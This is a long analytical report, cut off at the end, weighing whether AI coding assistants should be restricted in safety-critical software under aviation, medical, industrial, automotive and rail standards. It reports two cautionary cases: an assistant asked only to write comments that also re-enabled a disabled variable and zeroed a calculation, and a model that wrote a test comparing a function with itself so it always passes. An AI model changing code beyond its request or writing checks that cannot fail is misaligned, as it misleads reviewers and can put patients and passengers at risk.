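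The Johner Institute compares a model with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work, so varying answers do not automatically rule it out. People don't give identical answers every time, so a model that replaces a person doesn't have to either. But if conventional software already does the job with fully reproducible and correct results, a model whose answers vary is unacceptable. The old aviation rule allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, regardless of what they replaced.

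### What the FDA's guidance on software assurance covers

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that manufacturers use in production or in the quality system. It replaced a September 2025 version on 3 February 2026, the day after the FDA's new quality management system rule took effect. It makes no recommendations on verifying or validating the software in the device itself, and refers manufacturers to the FDA's older guidance on software validation for that. The code inside an infusion pump is therefore outside its scope, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

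It is less clear whether the guidance covers the assistant that wrote the code. Manufacturers can apply the FDA's approach to AI tools they use in production or the quality system. But the passage on development tools concerns tools that test or monitor production and quality-system software, and doesn't mention tools that write device software. If Johner Institute is right that development belongs to the quality system, a manufacturer could reasonably apply the same method to its coding assistant, though the FDA hasn't confirmed this in the guidance.

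Under that method, the manufacturer assesses each use of a program separately. If a team uses a spreadsheet only to record the temperature of a curing process, the supplier's testing and a correct installation may be enough. If the team adds a formula that calculates whether the process is working properly, it may have to validate the formula.

The FDA considers the risk high if a software failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Human checks can lower that risk. In one FDA example, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person inspects the materials before use, a mix-up shouldn't reach the patient, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. If the program also does the inspection, the risk is high, and the manufacturer has to match its effort to the possible harm to the patient.

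By the same reasoning, an AI that reviews pump code alongside a human would pose less risk than one that replaces the human. But a human check here only reduces the manufacturer's work in validating the tool, whereas in aviation, fully verifying the output removes the duty to qualify the tool.

### Is AI-written code "software of unknown provenance"?

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for software whose origins the manufacturer can't fully account for. SOUP includes off-the-shelf software that was not made for the device, such as an operating system or an open-source library, and older software without adequate records of its development.

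Manufacturers may use SOUP even in class C. RespiraWorks' template sets out most of the duties. Developers must mark each SOUP item in the architecture, consider whether its failure could endanger a patient, and check its published list of known bugs for relevant ones. During maintenance, they must watch for items that need an upgrade or have become obsolete. For classes B and C, the standard also requires the manufacturer to specify what each item must do and what hardware and software it needs to run.

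The case for treating AI-written code as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) is that nobody on the team may know why the code is written the way it is. The model learned from other people's programs and might reproduce parts of them. Two engineers at StarFish Medical, which designs medical devices, compare AI code in *What Is "Vibe Coding" and Should I Use It* to any other software that a developer includes, except that it comes without documentation.

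The case against is that an assistant writes code on request for this device, so the code didn't exist beforehand and isn't generally available. The team can also have all the usual records, including the requirement, design, review and test results. BioT, a vendor to device makers, applies the label only to third-party packages that the AI brings in, and would review and verify the AI's own code like any other. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) also reserves the label for third-party packages. Despite their comparison, StarFish Medical's engineers also want AI code treated like other software. They add that developers should discard generated code they don't understand, even if it works.

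The case against classing AI-generated code as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) is stronger for new code. For old code, it depends on the records. Suppose a doctor generated a prototype with an AI chatbot two years ago, and a manufacturer now wants to build it into a product. Nobody kept the prompts or wrote requirements. The prototype is previously developed software without adequate records, so it is SOUP, as it would be if the doctor had written it by hand. CodeSecure, a toolmaker, even argues that off-the-shelf software from a reputable safety specialist isn't SOUP. This stretches the definition, but it shows how much weight some people in the industry give to provenance.

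Calling newly generated code SOUP might also reduce the manufacturer's work. The standard requires a detailed design for class C code that the manufacturer writes, and verification of each unit. Manufacturers rarely do either for SOUP, because they often lack the design or even the source code, so a manufacturer could try to use the label to avoid both. The remaining duties would be of little use, since new code has no published list of known bugs. The 2015 amendment limits this tactic with a note that a complete medical device software system cannot itself be SOUP.

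No regulator appears to have ruled on whether AI-generated code counts as software of unknown provenance (SOUP). The closest the FDA comes is its definition of off-the-shelf software as a generally available component for which the manufacturer can't claim complete life cycle control. Code that a team specifies, reviews and maintains itself seems to fall outside that definition. *Ethics and regulation of generative AI in medical device development*, an academic study with a UK focus, describes information on how existing rules interact with generative AI as scarce. Most published opinions on SOUP come from companies that sell services or software to device makers, and these companies have some interest in a permissive answer.

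### The second edition of IEC 62304

A new edition could settle some of this, but it is years away. In early 2021, national standards bodies voted on an earlier attempt, IEC's *Health software* (2021), which would have extended the standard from medical devices to health software in general and replaced the safety classes with a "software process rigor level". According to Johner Institute, the draft was withdrawn around the end of 2021.

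The IEC has since started again. Its working group circulated a first committee draft in 2025 and received almost 1,500 comments. A second committee draft was due in the summer of 2026. In July 2026, Johner Institute expected the final draft no earlier than 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, while the IEC's own forecast was October 2028.

The 2025 draft again drops classes A, B and C. According to *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), by the testing and certification organisation NSF, level I roughly replaces class A, and level II replaces both B and C. If the final standard keeps this change, any restriction on AI that applied only to class C would refer to a class that no longer exists. Johner Institute reports that experts have discussed letting manufacturers bring back something like classes B and C within level II through their own development plans, but each company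 would then decide where to divide them.

The draft won't do much about AI. Jama Software's summary of a talk by Christian Kaestner, who is helping to draft the edition, lists among its topics why AI won't be a significant part. Slides by a member of the authoring team, hosted by the quality-software vendor Qualio, list new requirements for AI planning "when applicable" and a clearer account of which supporting items the manufacturer must control. It isn't clear whether the planning requirements concern AI inside the device or AI that helps to write its software. The clearer account of supporting items may matter more for coding assistants, since they now fit under clause 5.1.10.

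### Industrial plant: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its criticality levels are safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most critical. The 2010 edition sorts the tools that developers use into three classes:

- **T1:** the tool's output cannot contribute to the executable program, directly or indirectly. A text editor is an example.
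- **T2:** the tool helps to test or verify the software. A fault in it could leave a defect undiscovered but could not create one. A program that measures test coverage is an example.
- **T3:** the tool's output can contribute to the executable program. A compiler is an example.

A tool's class depends only on what the tool does, not on the SIL, although the standard's recommendations on certified tools vary with the SIL. T2 and T3 tools need a specification or manual that clearly defines their behaviour. The developer must assess how far the project relies on them and how they could fail, and take measures against the failures identified. For a T3 tool, the developer also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification, either from successful use on similar projects or from validation. Without that evidence, the developer must have effective ways to control failures that the tool's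 faults might cause in the finished system. The developer must qualify each new version of a tool again, but may rely on the earlier evidence if the differences are unlikely to matter.

An AI that writes code falls into T3, and one that writes tests or reviews code falls into T2. A compiler's manual and the definition of the programming language determine what correct output is, but no document defines what an assistant should produce from an English sentence, so developers have little basis for showing that it meets a specification. Successful past use doesn't help much either if the vendor replaces the model every few months. The realistic option is to control the effects of the tool's errors, which in practice means checking the code thoroughly.

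### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets criticality levels from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Its 2018 edition requires developers to grade each use of a tool by answering two questions.

The first is whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, or fail to detect one. If the developer can argue that it couldn't, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. The developer then estimates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. Together the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

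| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or no confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect on safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) under ISO 26262 means that a tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more trust. At TCL1 the tool needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3 the developer chooses among four methods: showing successful past use, evaluating how the toolmaker developed the tool, validating the tool, or using a tool developed to a safety standard. For ASIL D the standard most strongly recommends the last two.

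An assistant that writes braking code is clearly TI2. If the team reviews all the code against its requirements and tests it thoroughly, it can argue for TD1, and the assistant needs no qualification. If the only check is a quick look by the programmer who asked for the code, TD3 is more realistic. Whether the assistant needs qualification therefore depends on an estimate of how well people catch its mistakes. The standard calls for a conservative estimate when the choice is doubtful.

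### Railways: EN 50716

In 2023, the European railway software standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains. It uses the same tool classes as IEC 61508, T1 to T3, and has four SILs plus a lower grade called basic integrity.

The rail standard is more explicit than IEC 61508 about what counts as evidence for T3 tools. The developer must show that the tool's output conforms to its specification or that the process detects failures in the output. One way to do this is to carry out the same steps that would follow manual work. A signalling company could therefore let an assistant write code and put it through the same checks as its programmers' code. The assistant would still be a T3 tool, so the company would have to justify choosing it, identify how it might fail and keep a specification or manual for it.

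### The schemes side by side

The table leaves out exceptions and compares what each scheme requires when a tool helps to produce or check safety-critical software.

| Sector and rules | What triggers scrutiny | Grades for tools | Does checking the output remove the need to qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330 | The tool could insert or miss an error, and the developer skips checks that the standard requires | Five (TQL-1 to TQL-5) | Yes, if the checks meet every objective that the tool's output affects |
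| Medical software: IEC 62304 | The tool could affect the software (classes B and C) | None | There is no duty to qualify, only to plan for and control tools |
| Medical quality systems: ISO 13485 and the FDA's Part 820 | The company uses the software in production or its quality system | None; effort in proportion to risk | Not in the text; Johner Institute infers an exemption, and the FDA's guidance lowers the risk rating |
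| Industrial: IEC 61508 | The tool's output could reach the program or hide a defect | Three (T1 to T3) | Partly; checks can make up for missing evidence about the tool, but other duties remain |
| Automotive: ISO 26262 | The tool could introduce or miss an error, and the process may not catch it | Three (TCL1 to TCL3) | Yes, if the developer has high confidence that the checks will catch the tool's errors |
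| Rail: EN 50716 | The tool's output could reach the program or hide a defect | Three (T1 to T3) | Largely; the checks used for manual work can serve as evidence, but other duties remain |

Apart from IEC 62304, all of these schemes weigh the damage a tool's mistake could do against the chance that something later will catch it. None of them bases the amount of scrutiny on whether the tool is a compiler or a language model, though ISO and IEC committees have since taken up AI as a development tool in separate documents. The schemes also treat an assistant similarly when people check its output in full. The developer can use it if the checks are good enough.

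The rules differ in how precisely they define adequate checking. Aviation rules list objectives that the checks either meet or do not. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, calls for a high degree of confidence, which leaves more to the developer's judgement. In the medical field, consultants have inferred from the rules that full verification is a reason not to validate a tool, but nobody has defined full verification.

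Taken literally, ISO 13485 is stricter than aviation rules in requiring a company to validate an assistant even if people check everything it writes. But IEC 62304 doesn't grade tools by the harm the software could do, and its lower classes require fewer checks on the code, so "fully verified" code can have had less checking in class B than in class C. IEC 62304 also doesn't require independent verification, which matters even more for AI. The developer who prompted an assistant to write the pump's dose calculation can be the only person who reviews it, even in class C.

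## The case for adding no rules on AI assistance

Existing rules already let a developer use an unqualified AI assistant on Level A software if the team verifies everything it produces, and opponents of new rules think that is enough. Their main argument is that regulators judge evidence about the software, so it makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Some go further and argue that restricting AI would make dangerous systems less safe, because AI can find faults that people miss and could speed up repairs that nobody has time for.

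### Evidence about the code, not its author

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers obtain FDA clearance, makes the main argument most bluntly. It reports that many regulatory consultants consider AI-generated code incompatible with clearance because the code is opaque, pulls in unchecked packages and has no link to written requirements. Innolitics agrees that a language model cannot produce code that complies with IEC 62304 by itself. But it argues that "No code is inherently compliant" and that an engineer who types Python into a text editor isn't producing compliant code either. On this view, compliance depends on the evidence around the code and the record of where it came from. Innolitics says the FDA sees the documentation, the risk file and the test evidence, all of which must be true of the code, but never the code itself.

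The same reasoning applies to aviation. If an assistant gets the elevator program's 250-knot limit wrong, it writes the same faulty line a careless programmer would, and the same test catches it. Programmers vary widely in skill, but DO-178C has no objective for grading them, because its checks are already designed on the assumption that competent people make mistakes.

This argument is incomplete, because the number of errors left in finished software depends on how many the author made as well as on how many the checks catch. If the checks catch 99 of every 100 errors, code that starts with 100 errors ends up with one, while code that starts with 300 ends up with three. Likewise, an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than people would leave safer code. So regulators can ignore who wrote the code only if AI's errors are about as numerous as people's and about as easy to catch, or if the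 checks catch practically every error.

The Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for US aerospace companies, makes a broader version of the argument in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. It wants regulators to hold AI to no higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk, and to start new rulemaking only when it is "truly needed".

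These principles concern AI in aviation generally, not coding tools. One of them separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in operation, a distinction that matters mainly for AI aboard the aircraft. Still, if the association opposes extra requirements for AI that helps to run an aircraft, it would presumably oppose them for AI used only in development. Its members would also have to pay to comply with any new rules. The association does accept new rules where regulators find a gap in the old ones, and much of the dispute over coding assistants is about whether such a gap exists.

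### Clearing AI-written code under the FDA's present rules

Innolitics also explains how to take AI-written code through the FDA's existing process. Its hypothetical example is a team of cardiologists who have used a language model to write a program that detects early signs of heart failure in recordings from a wearable heart monitor. The prototype works well on their test data, but it has no error handling or documentation and relies on unverified open-source packages. A traditional consultant would probably tell them to throw it away and start again, which Innolitics thinks would cost a year or more. It would keep the code and build a regulated product around it:

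1. Treat the algorithm as a black box, and write down what data it accepts, what it produces and how accurate it has to be.
2. Work out what could go wrong, such as corrupted data, a false alarm or a doctor misreading the result, and choose a safeguard for each hazard.
3. Write a "wrapper", a layer of software that rejects bad input, handles crashes safely and checks that each result falls within expected limits.
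4. List all the third-party packages, check them for known security flaws and replace the unsafe ones.
5. Test the whole system, including unusual inputs, and link every requirement to a safeguard and a passing test.

Innolitics argues that the FDA has adapted to changes in software development before. For two decades, device makers believed they had to finish each stage before starting the next, but IEC 62304 never required this, and the FDA now clears software that teams develop in two-week cycles. It has also cleared programs with no screen of their own. These precedents are weaker than Innolitics suggests, because they changed how teams organised or packaged their work without putting code into a device that nobody on the team had written.

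The wrapper can stop a crash or an absurd result, but it can't catch a heart-failure detector that wrongly reports a sick patient as healthy, because that answer is well-formed. Only testing against patients with known diagnoses, or a careful reading of the algorithm, would reveal the fault. For class C software, the manufacturer also needs a detailed design, which it can't write for a black box.

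Innolitics's working practices are stricter than the black-box step implies. When its engineers use AI agents, they write the specification first, limit the length and complexity of each function, and don't count generated code as finished until someone has reviewed it and signed it off. Innolitics offers these as good practices within the present rules, although a regulator writing rules for AI assistants could borrow much of the list.

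Innolitics sells software development, regulatory advice and a "Guaranteed Clearance" service, so it gains customers if manufacturers believe they can salvage their AI prototypes. Because it guarantees clearance, it presumably also loses money when the FDA refuses, which gives it some reason to be right.

### AI as a finder of faults

The best recent support for the claim that restrictions would reduce safety comes from PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Sabin (2026) called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*.

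One of the flaws has a more complicated history. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) draws on a statement from the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language. The flaw dates back to a 2024 security audit, after which the maintainers took no action. They couldn't agree on a repair because the options risked breaking other people's software or opening new weaknesses. Nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who knew that part of PHP well enough had other work to do. Work on a repair stalled and restarted for months.

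AI companies then reviewed the code and raised the alarm in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that AI-assisted researchers took two weeks to turn the two-year-old bug into working attacks. For this flaw at least, AI was more useful for proving that the bug was dangerous than for finding it.

That supports the argument about staffing, because the maintainers of a program used worldwide left a known weakness open partly because too few people could fix it. A company with a 15-year-old infusion pump or plant controller, whose programmers left long ago, may be worse off. If AI can read that code, explain it and draft a repair, a ban could leave faults in place that the company would otherwise fix.

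But PHP runs websites, so the evidence applies only partly to safety-critical software. Much embedded software is written in C, as PHP itself is, so AI would probably find similar flaws in some of it. Flight software has already gone through requirement tracing and coverage tests of a kind that PHP never went through, so an audit would probably find fewer faults in it than in lightly checked industrial or medical code.

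Even a one-line repair to accepted airborne software needs its own impact analysis and new verification. If AI audits reveal faults faster than teams can verify the repairs, the number of known but unresolved faults will grow, as happened on a small scale with PHP.

Attackers can use AI whatever regulators decide. The researchers built working attacks in two weeks, which gives some idea of how quickly a hostile team might do the same. Defenders who could not use similar tools would be at a serious disadvantage.

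This is a strong reason to let AI search for faults, but a much weaker reason to let it write the code. A regulator could bar AI from writing flight controls and still let every team run an AI audit on top of the required human checks. Such an audit already needs no qualification. The safety argument therefore counts far more against a broad ban on AI assistance than against a narrow ban on AI-written code.

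### How much faster AI makes developers

A restriction would also slow development, though researchers disagree about how much. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the early trials. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a set JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. In another, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, the average gain was 26%, but senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. But in early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI on tasks in their own projects, although they believed it had made them faster.

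That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish a speed-up.

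METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

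People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts even these figures. It examined the seven most extreme answers and could see the finished work for two of them. It was confident that both respondents had overstated the gain.

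Other researchers have found the same gap between impressions and measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants. Among the productivity results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures.

Newer models are clearly better, but it is hard to establish how much time they save over working by hand. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster using one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure the total gain. The task also suits AI unusually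 well, because timing the program shows at once whether a change has worked. Checking a flight control function against its requirements is harder.

### What happens to the gains when checking is the bottleneck

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers for about four months. Engineers who took up agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that colleagues review before it enters the product. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so this wasn't a controlled trial. Microsoft also has a financial interest in such tools because it owns GitHub, which makes Copilot.

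Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined later stages of the process. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late or not at all. The table gives their estimates for simple assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents.

| Measure of work | Simple assistants | Agents |
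|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change; the data rule out more than +12% |

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, where AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

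None of these studies set out to measure teams that work under DO-178C or IEC 62304. Checking takes up far more of the effort there, so the gains would probably be smaller still. Suppose, for illustration, that requirements and design take 20% of the work on a Level A project, coding 20% and verification 60%. An assistant that doubles the speed of coding saves 10% of the total, and one that writes code instantly saves only 20%. If the first assistant's code also makes verification take a sixth longer, its saving disappears. Wittig and colleagues also found that gains tend to shrink as tasks become more complex.

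Larger savings would have to come from verification, for example by having an AI draft tests that people review. If the developer drops the human review, the existing rules require the AI to be qualified. So a ban on AI-written Level A code might cost manufacturers fairly little, which weakens one of the main arguments against it. Small savings could also create a risk, because a manager who pays for an assistant and sees no saving has a reason to hurry the reviewers.

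### Errors at machine pace, and authors who don't understand the code

Critics of the no-rules position can reply that the existing checks assume, without stating it, that errors arrive no faster than people can write code and that the author understands the code. AI agents undermine both assumptions. Innolitics itself uses the term "Dark Code" for code that no human has read, and describes it as a by-product of agents that write, test and deploy software on their own. eu-LISA warns that over-reliance on such agents is likely to produce error-prone software, with potentially severe security gaps, unless people review it stringently.

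Opponents of new rules have a good answer to concerns about the pace of AI-generated code, because the required checks don't shrink as the amount of code grows. Each new function in a Level A program still needs a requirement, tests and an independent review, so extra code should wait for review instead of reaching the aircraft. Chen and Stratton's results fit this, since agents produced much more code but firms didn't finish significantly more work. Code generators have also produced source code for aircraft at machine speed for decades.

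The comparison with code generators is limited. They follow fixed rules, so a reviewer who understands one example of a pattern largely understands the rest, whereas an assistant may write the same speed limit differently each time. Chen and Stratton show that reviewers spent longer and objected more often, as one would hope, but their measures don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Errors missed by tired reviewers are also harder for an auditor to see than a backlog.

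The objection that programmers may not understand AI-written code is harder to answer. A programmer who writes the elevator limit by hand has to decide what the program should do if the airspeed sensor fails, and may notice that the requirements don't cover it. This works as a check, though no standard lists it as one. An assistant may pick a plausible behaviour without raising the question, and the programmer who accepts the code may never consider it. If so, nobody can tell the reviewer why the function works that way. DO-178C often leaves the reasons for its objectives unstated, so it is hard to tell how far the standard relied on programmers understanding their own code.

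The case for adding no rules is therefore strongest in aviation at Levels A and B, where an independent reviewer can refuse code that nobody can explain. It is weakest for medical devices, because IEC 62304 requires no such reviewer. Regulators could close that gap without mentioning AI by requiring an independent reviewer for all class C software.

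## The case for barring AI assistance from the most critical software

Few specialists in safety-critical software publicly call for an outright ban on AI assistance. The cautious ones mostly want people to check its work, or to keep it away from particular tasks, until someone finds a way to qualify it. A case for a ban at the highest criticality levels therefore has to rely on the arguments of people who mostly don't call for one.

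### What the cautious practitioners want barred

Regulators could bar all AI use on the most critical software, bar only code that nobody on the team understands, or bar only the use of AI to check its own work.

Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant in Germany, comes closest to rejecting all use of AI. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he wrote that if you ask anybody whether code from a language model can satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, the quick answer is "no". The software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and nobody would believe a model's claim to have met them all.

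This is a prediction about certification, not a proposal for a new rule, and it is strongest when a model does all the work alone. A team that writes those documents itself and uses an assistant only for the code doesn't rely on the model's claims. Ladkin adds that, as far as he knows, none of the standards has provisions for code written by a language model, although their rules on tools apply to an assistant as they do to any other program.

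Most outright bans come from employers. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* cites a 2025 survey of 785 developers by Black Duck, which sells code-scanning tools. A quarter of their organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, but in most of those, developers said they used the assistants anyway.

StarFish Medical describes a developer who asked an AI assistant only to write comments. The assistant also reactivated an old, disabled variable, which hid another variable of the same name and set the result of a calculation to zero. StarFish wants developers to discard code they can't explain, and its guidance starts from the rule that AI must never change code without the developer's knowledge. The firm still uses assistants for small, contained tasks.

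*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of the danger of AI checking its own work. An engineer asks a model for tests of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model writes a test that calculates the expected temperature by calling the same function. The test compares the function with itself, so it passes even if the function is wrong. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells an AI tool for checking space and avionics projects, so he has a commercial reason to prefer controlled use to a ban. He wants teams to track everything AI produces and whether anyone has reviewed it.

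In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk to a group that works on using Linux in safety-critical systems, Olivier Charrier (2026) of the embedded-software company Wind River takes a similar position. He sees value in AI that works out what old code is meant to do and drafts the missing requirements, but he concludes, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop." In effect, he wants a temporary bar on AI working unchecked. Thomas and Wagner count unwarranted rejection of these tools as a risk, alongside over-reliance on them.

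### Can anyone qualify a language model?

The best-developed argument for a ban starts from tool qualification, which Seres calls "currently not feasible" for language models. The argument is that if nobody can show that a tool deserves trust, it should not be used to develop software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Qualification faces four obstacles, some more serious than others.

The most serious problem is that an AI assistant, unlike a code generator, accepts any English sentence, so there are no requirements to test the model against. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification among the basic problems of verifying AI.

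Measuring how often the model is wrong is a possible substitute, and Charrier asks whether anyone could estimate its rates of missed errors and false alarms. Low error rates are hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a tool errs less than once in 1,000 tasks, a team must test it on about 3,000 representative tasks without finding an error. For a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million. Someone must also know the right answer to each task.

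The result would hold only for similar tasks, and it is hard to say which tasks are similar. Rob Alexander, a lecturer at the University of York who draws on its work on safety-critical systems, observes in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that people struggle to tell what generative AI does well from what it does badly.

A narrow job, such as flagging loops with no limit, avoids much of this difficulty. Seres recommends training separate models for specific uses and having a team verify each one for its use. So the difficulty blocks the qualification of a general-purpose assistant, but not of every tool that contains a language model.

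The second obstacle is that reviewers can't inspect how a model works. Vendors keep many models secret, but publishing them wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no reviewer can read those as a design. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and nearly all of it executes on every request, so a test suite could cover every statement and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves.

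In a draft amendment to EN 50716 (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*), the European committee for railway software describes the same difficulty with machine learning inside trains and signals. Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so nobody knows how much of it the tests have covered, and other methods such as static analysis can't make up for this.

This obstacle probably rules out, for now, using AI to write Level A code without checking its output, because TQL-1 qualification requires the tool's design and tests of its structure. It hardly matters for an AI that only replaces a human reviewer, because TQL-5 qualification depends on how the tool performs in use.

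Charrier mainly objects that AI's results are probabilistic and fit poorly with the predictability that qualification expects. This is the easiest obstacle to remove. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. A team can get the same output every time by always taking the most likely word and running one fixed version of the model on the same equipment with the same settings.

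But repeatable output can still be wrong. A model that misreads "above 250 knots" as "at or above 250 knots" will do so on every run. Repeatability is also less useful in a model than in a compiler, because a model may respond differently to two wordings of the same requirement. Its input also includes any project files it has read, and Seres warns that a model given too much material loses track of key information.

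The last obstacle is that each new version of a model would need qualifying again. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so a cautious team would have to repeat all the tests, not just those a change calls into question. This would be expensive but possible, and a team can avoid it by keeping one downloadable model for the whole project, as it might keep an old compiler, and accepting that newer models will surpass it. The railway committee suggests local copies for tools that keep changing, and wants developers to record the versions of any models those tools depend on.

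TR 5469 comes closest to official support for the argument as a whole. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

TR 5469 applies these classes both to AI inside a system and to AI used only to develop it. The report suggests that deep-learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III than in Class I. A language model in Class III would therefore have no recognised route to acceptance, even as a development tool. However, the report is guidance and sets no requirements, and most of it concerns AI that runs in the product.

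### From "nobody can qualify it" to "nobody should use it"

Even if all four obstacles stood, they wouldn't justify a ban by themselves, because a team may use an unqualified assistant if people verify everything it writes. Charrier and Seres both accept only that arrangement. A team could also leave the assistant unqualified and qualify the program that checks its code.

Supporters of a ban therefore need a further premise, that verification is less dependable for AI-written code than for code written by people. For Level A software, the most critical category, they can reasonably appeal to the lack of evidence. Nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, so if AI changed the kinds of mistakes that reach reviewers, the effect might not show until an accident. Coding is a small part of the work on Level A software, so a regulator could well decide that the modest amount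 of work AI would save isn't worth an unknown risk.

The weakness of this argument is that the risk need not stay unknown. Researchers can plant faults in code, or collect faults that assistants have actually made, and count how many the required checks catch. If the checks catch as large a share of faults in AI-written code as in human-written code, ignorance of the risk is no longer a good reason for a ban. This suggests a suspension with a stated test for ending it rather than a permanent ban.

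A ban on AI-written code would also not cover the work that Alexander worries about most. Engineers could still use generative AI for hazard analysis, accident analysis or the written argument that a system is safe. In Alexander's view, these activities are valuable because engineers discover things about the system that they didn't know, not because they produce documents such as lists of hazards. If AI drafts the hazard list, the list may look complete even though nobody has learned anything, and there is no way to tell from the list alone. He recommends "great caution" in using AI for this work rather than prohibiting it.

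Using AI to draft the safety assessment matters more than the assessment's distance from the code suggests, because checks on the code can't correct a faulty assessment. If an AI-drafted assessment overlooks a possible failure of the airspeed sensor, the elevator program can pass every later check and still be dangerous. Tests can at least prove code wrong. By Alexander's reasoning, the case for barring AI is arguably stronger for the safety assessment than for the code.

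### Would engineers lose the skill to check?

Full verification depends on people who can read a function and see what is wrong with it. Engineers who seldom write code may get worse at this, and new engineers may never become good at it. Full verification would then catch less, even if reviewers were just as careful. StarFish Medical's engineers believe nothing replaces writing your own code for understanding what software does.

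Their view and Alexander's point about insight are practitioners' judgements, and neither they nor Alexander report a trial. A convincing trial would have to last for months. It might randomly assign engineers to work with or without AI assistants, then have both groups review the same code containing known faults. A short experiment on beginners would show something about learning, but little about whether experienced avionics reviewers lose their skill.

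Even if using AI does erode engineers' skills, banning it only for Level A software would be a poor remedy. Engineers on those teams trained at universities and earlier employers that the ban wouldn't cover, and a firm that can't use AI on its flight controls may still use it for everything else. A regulator could address skill directly, for example by requiring reviewers of the most critical code to show periodically that they can find planted faults. This would also identify reviewers whose skills were poor for reasons other than AI.

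### One model, many products

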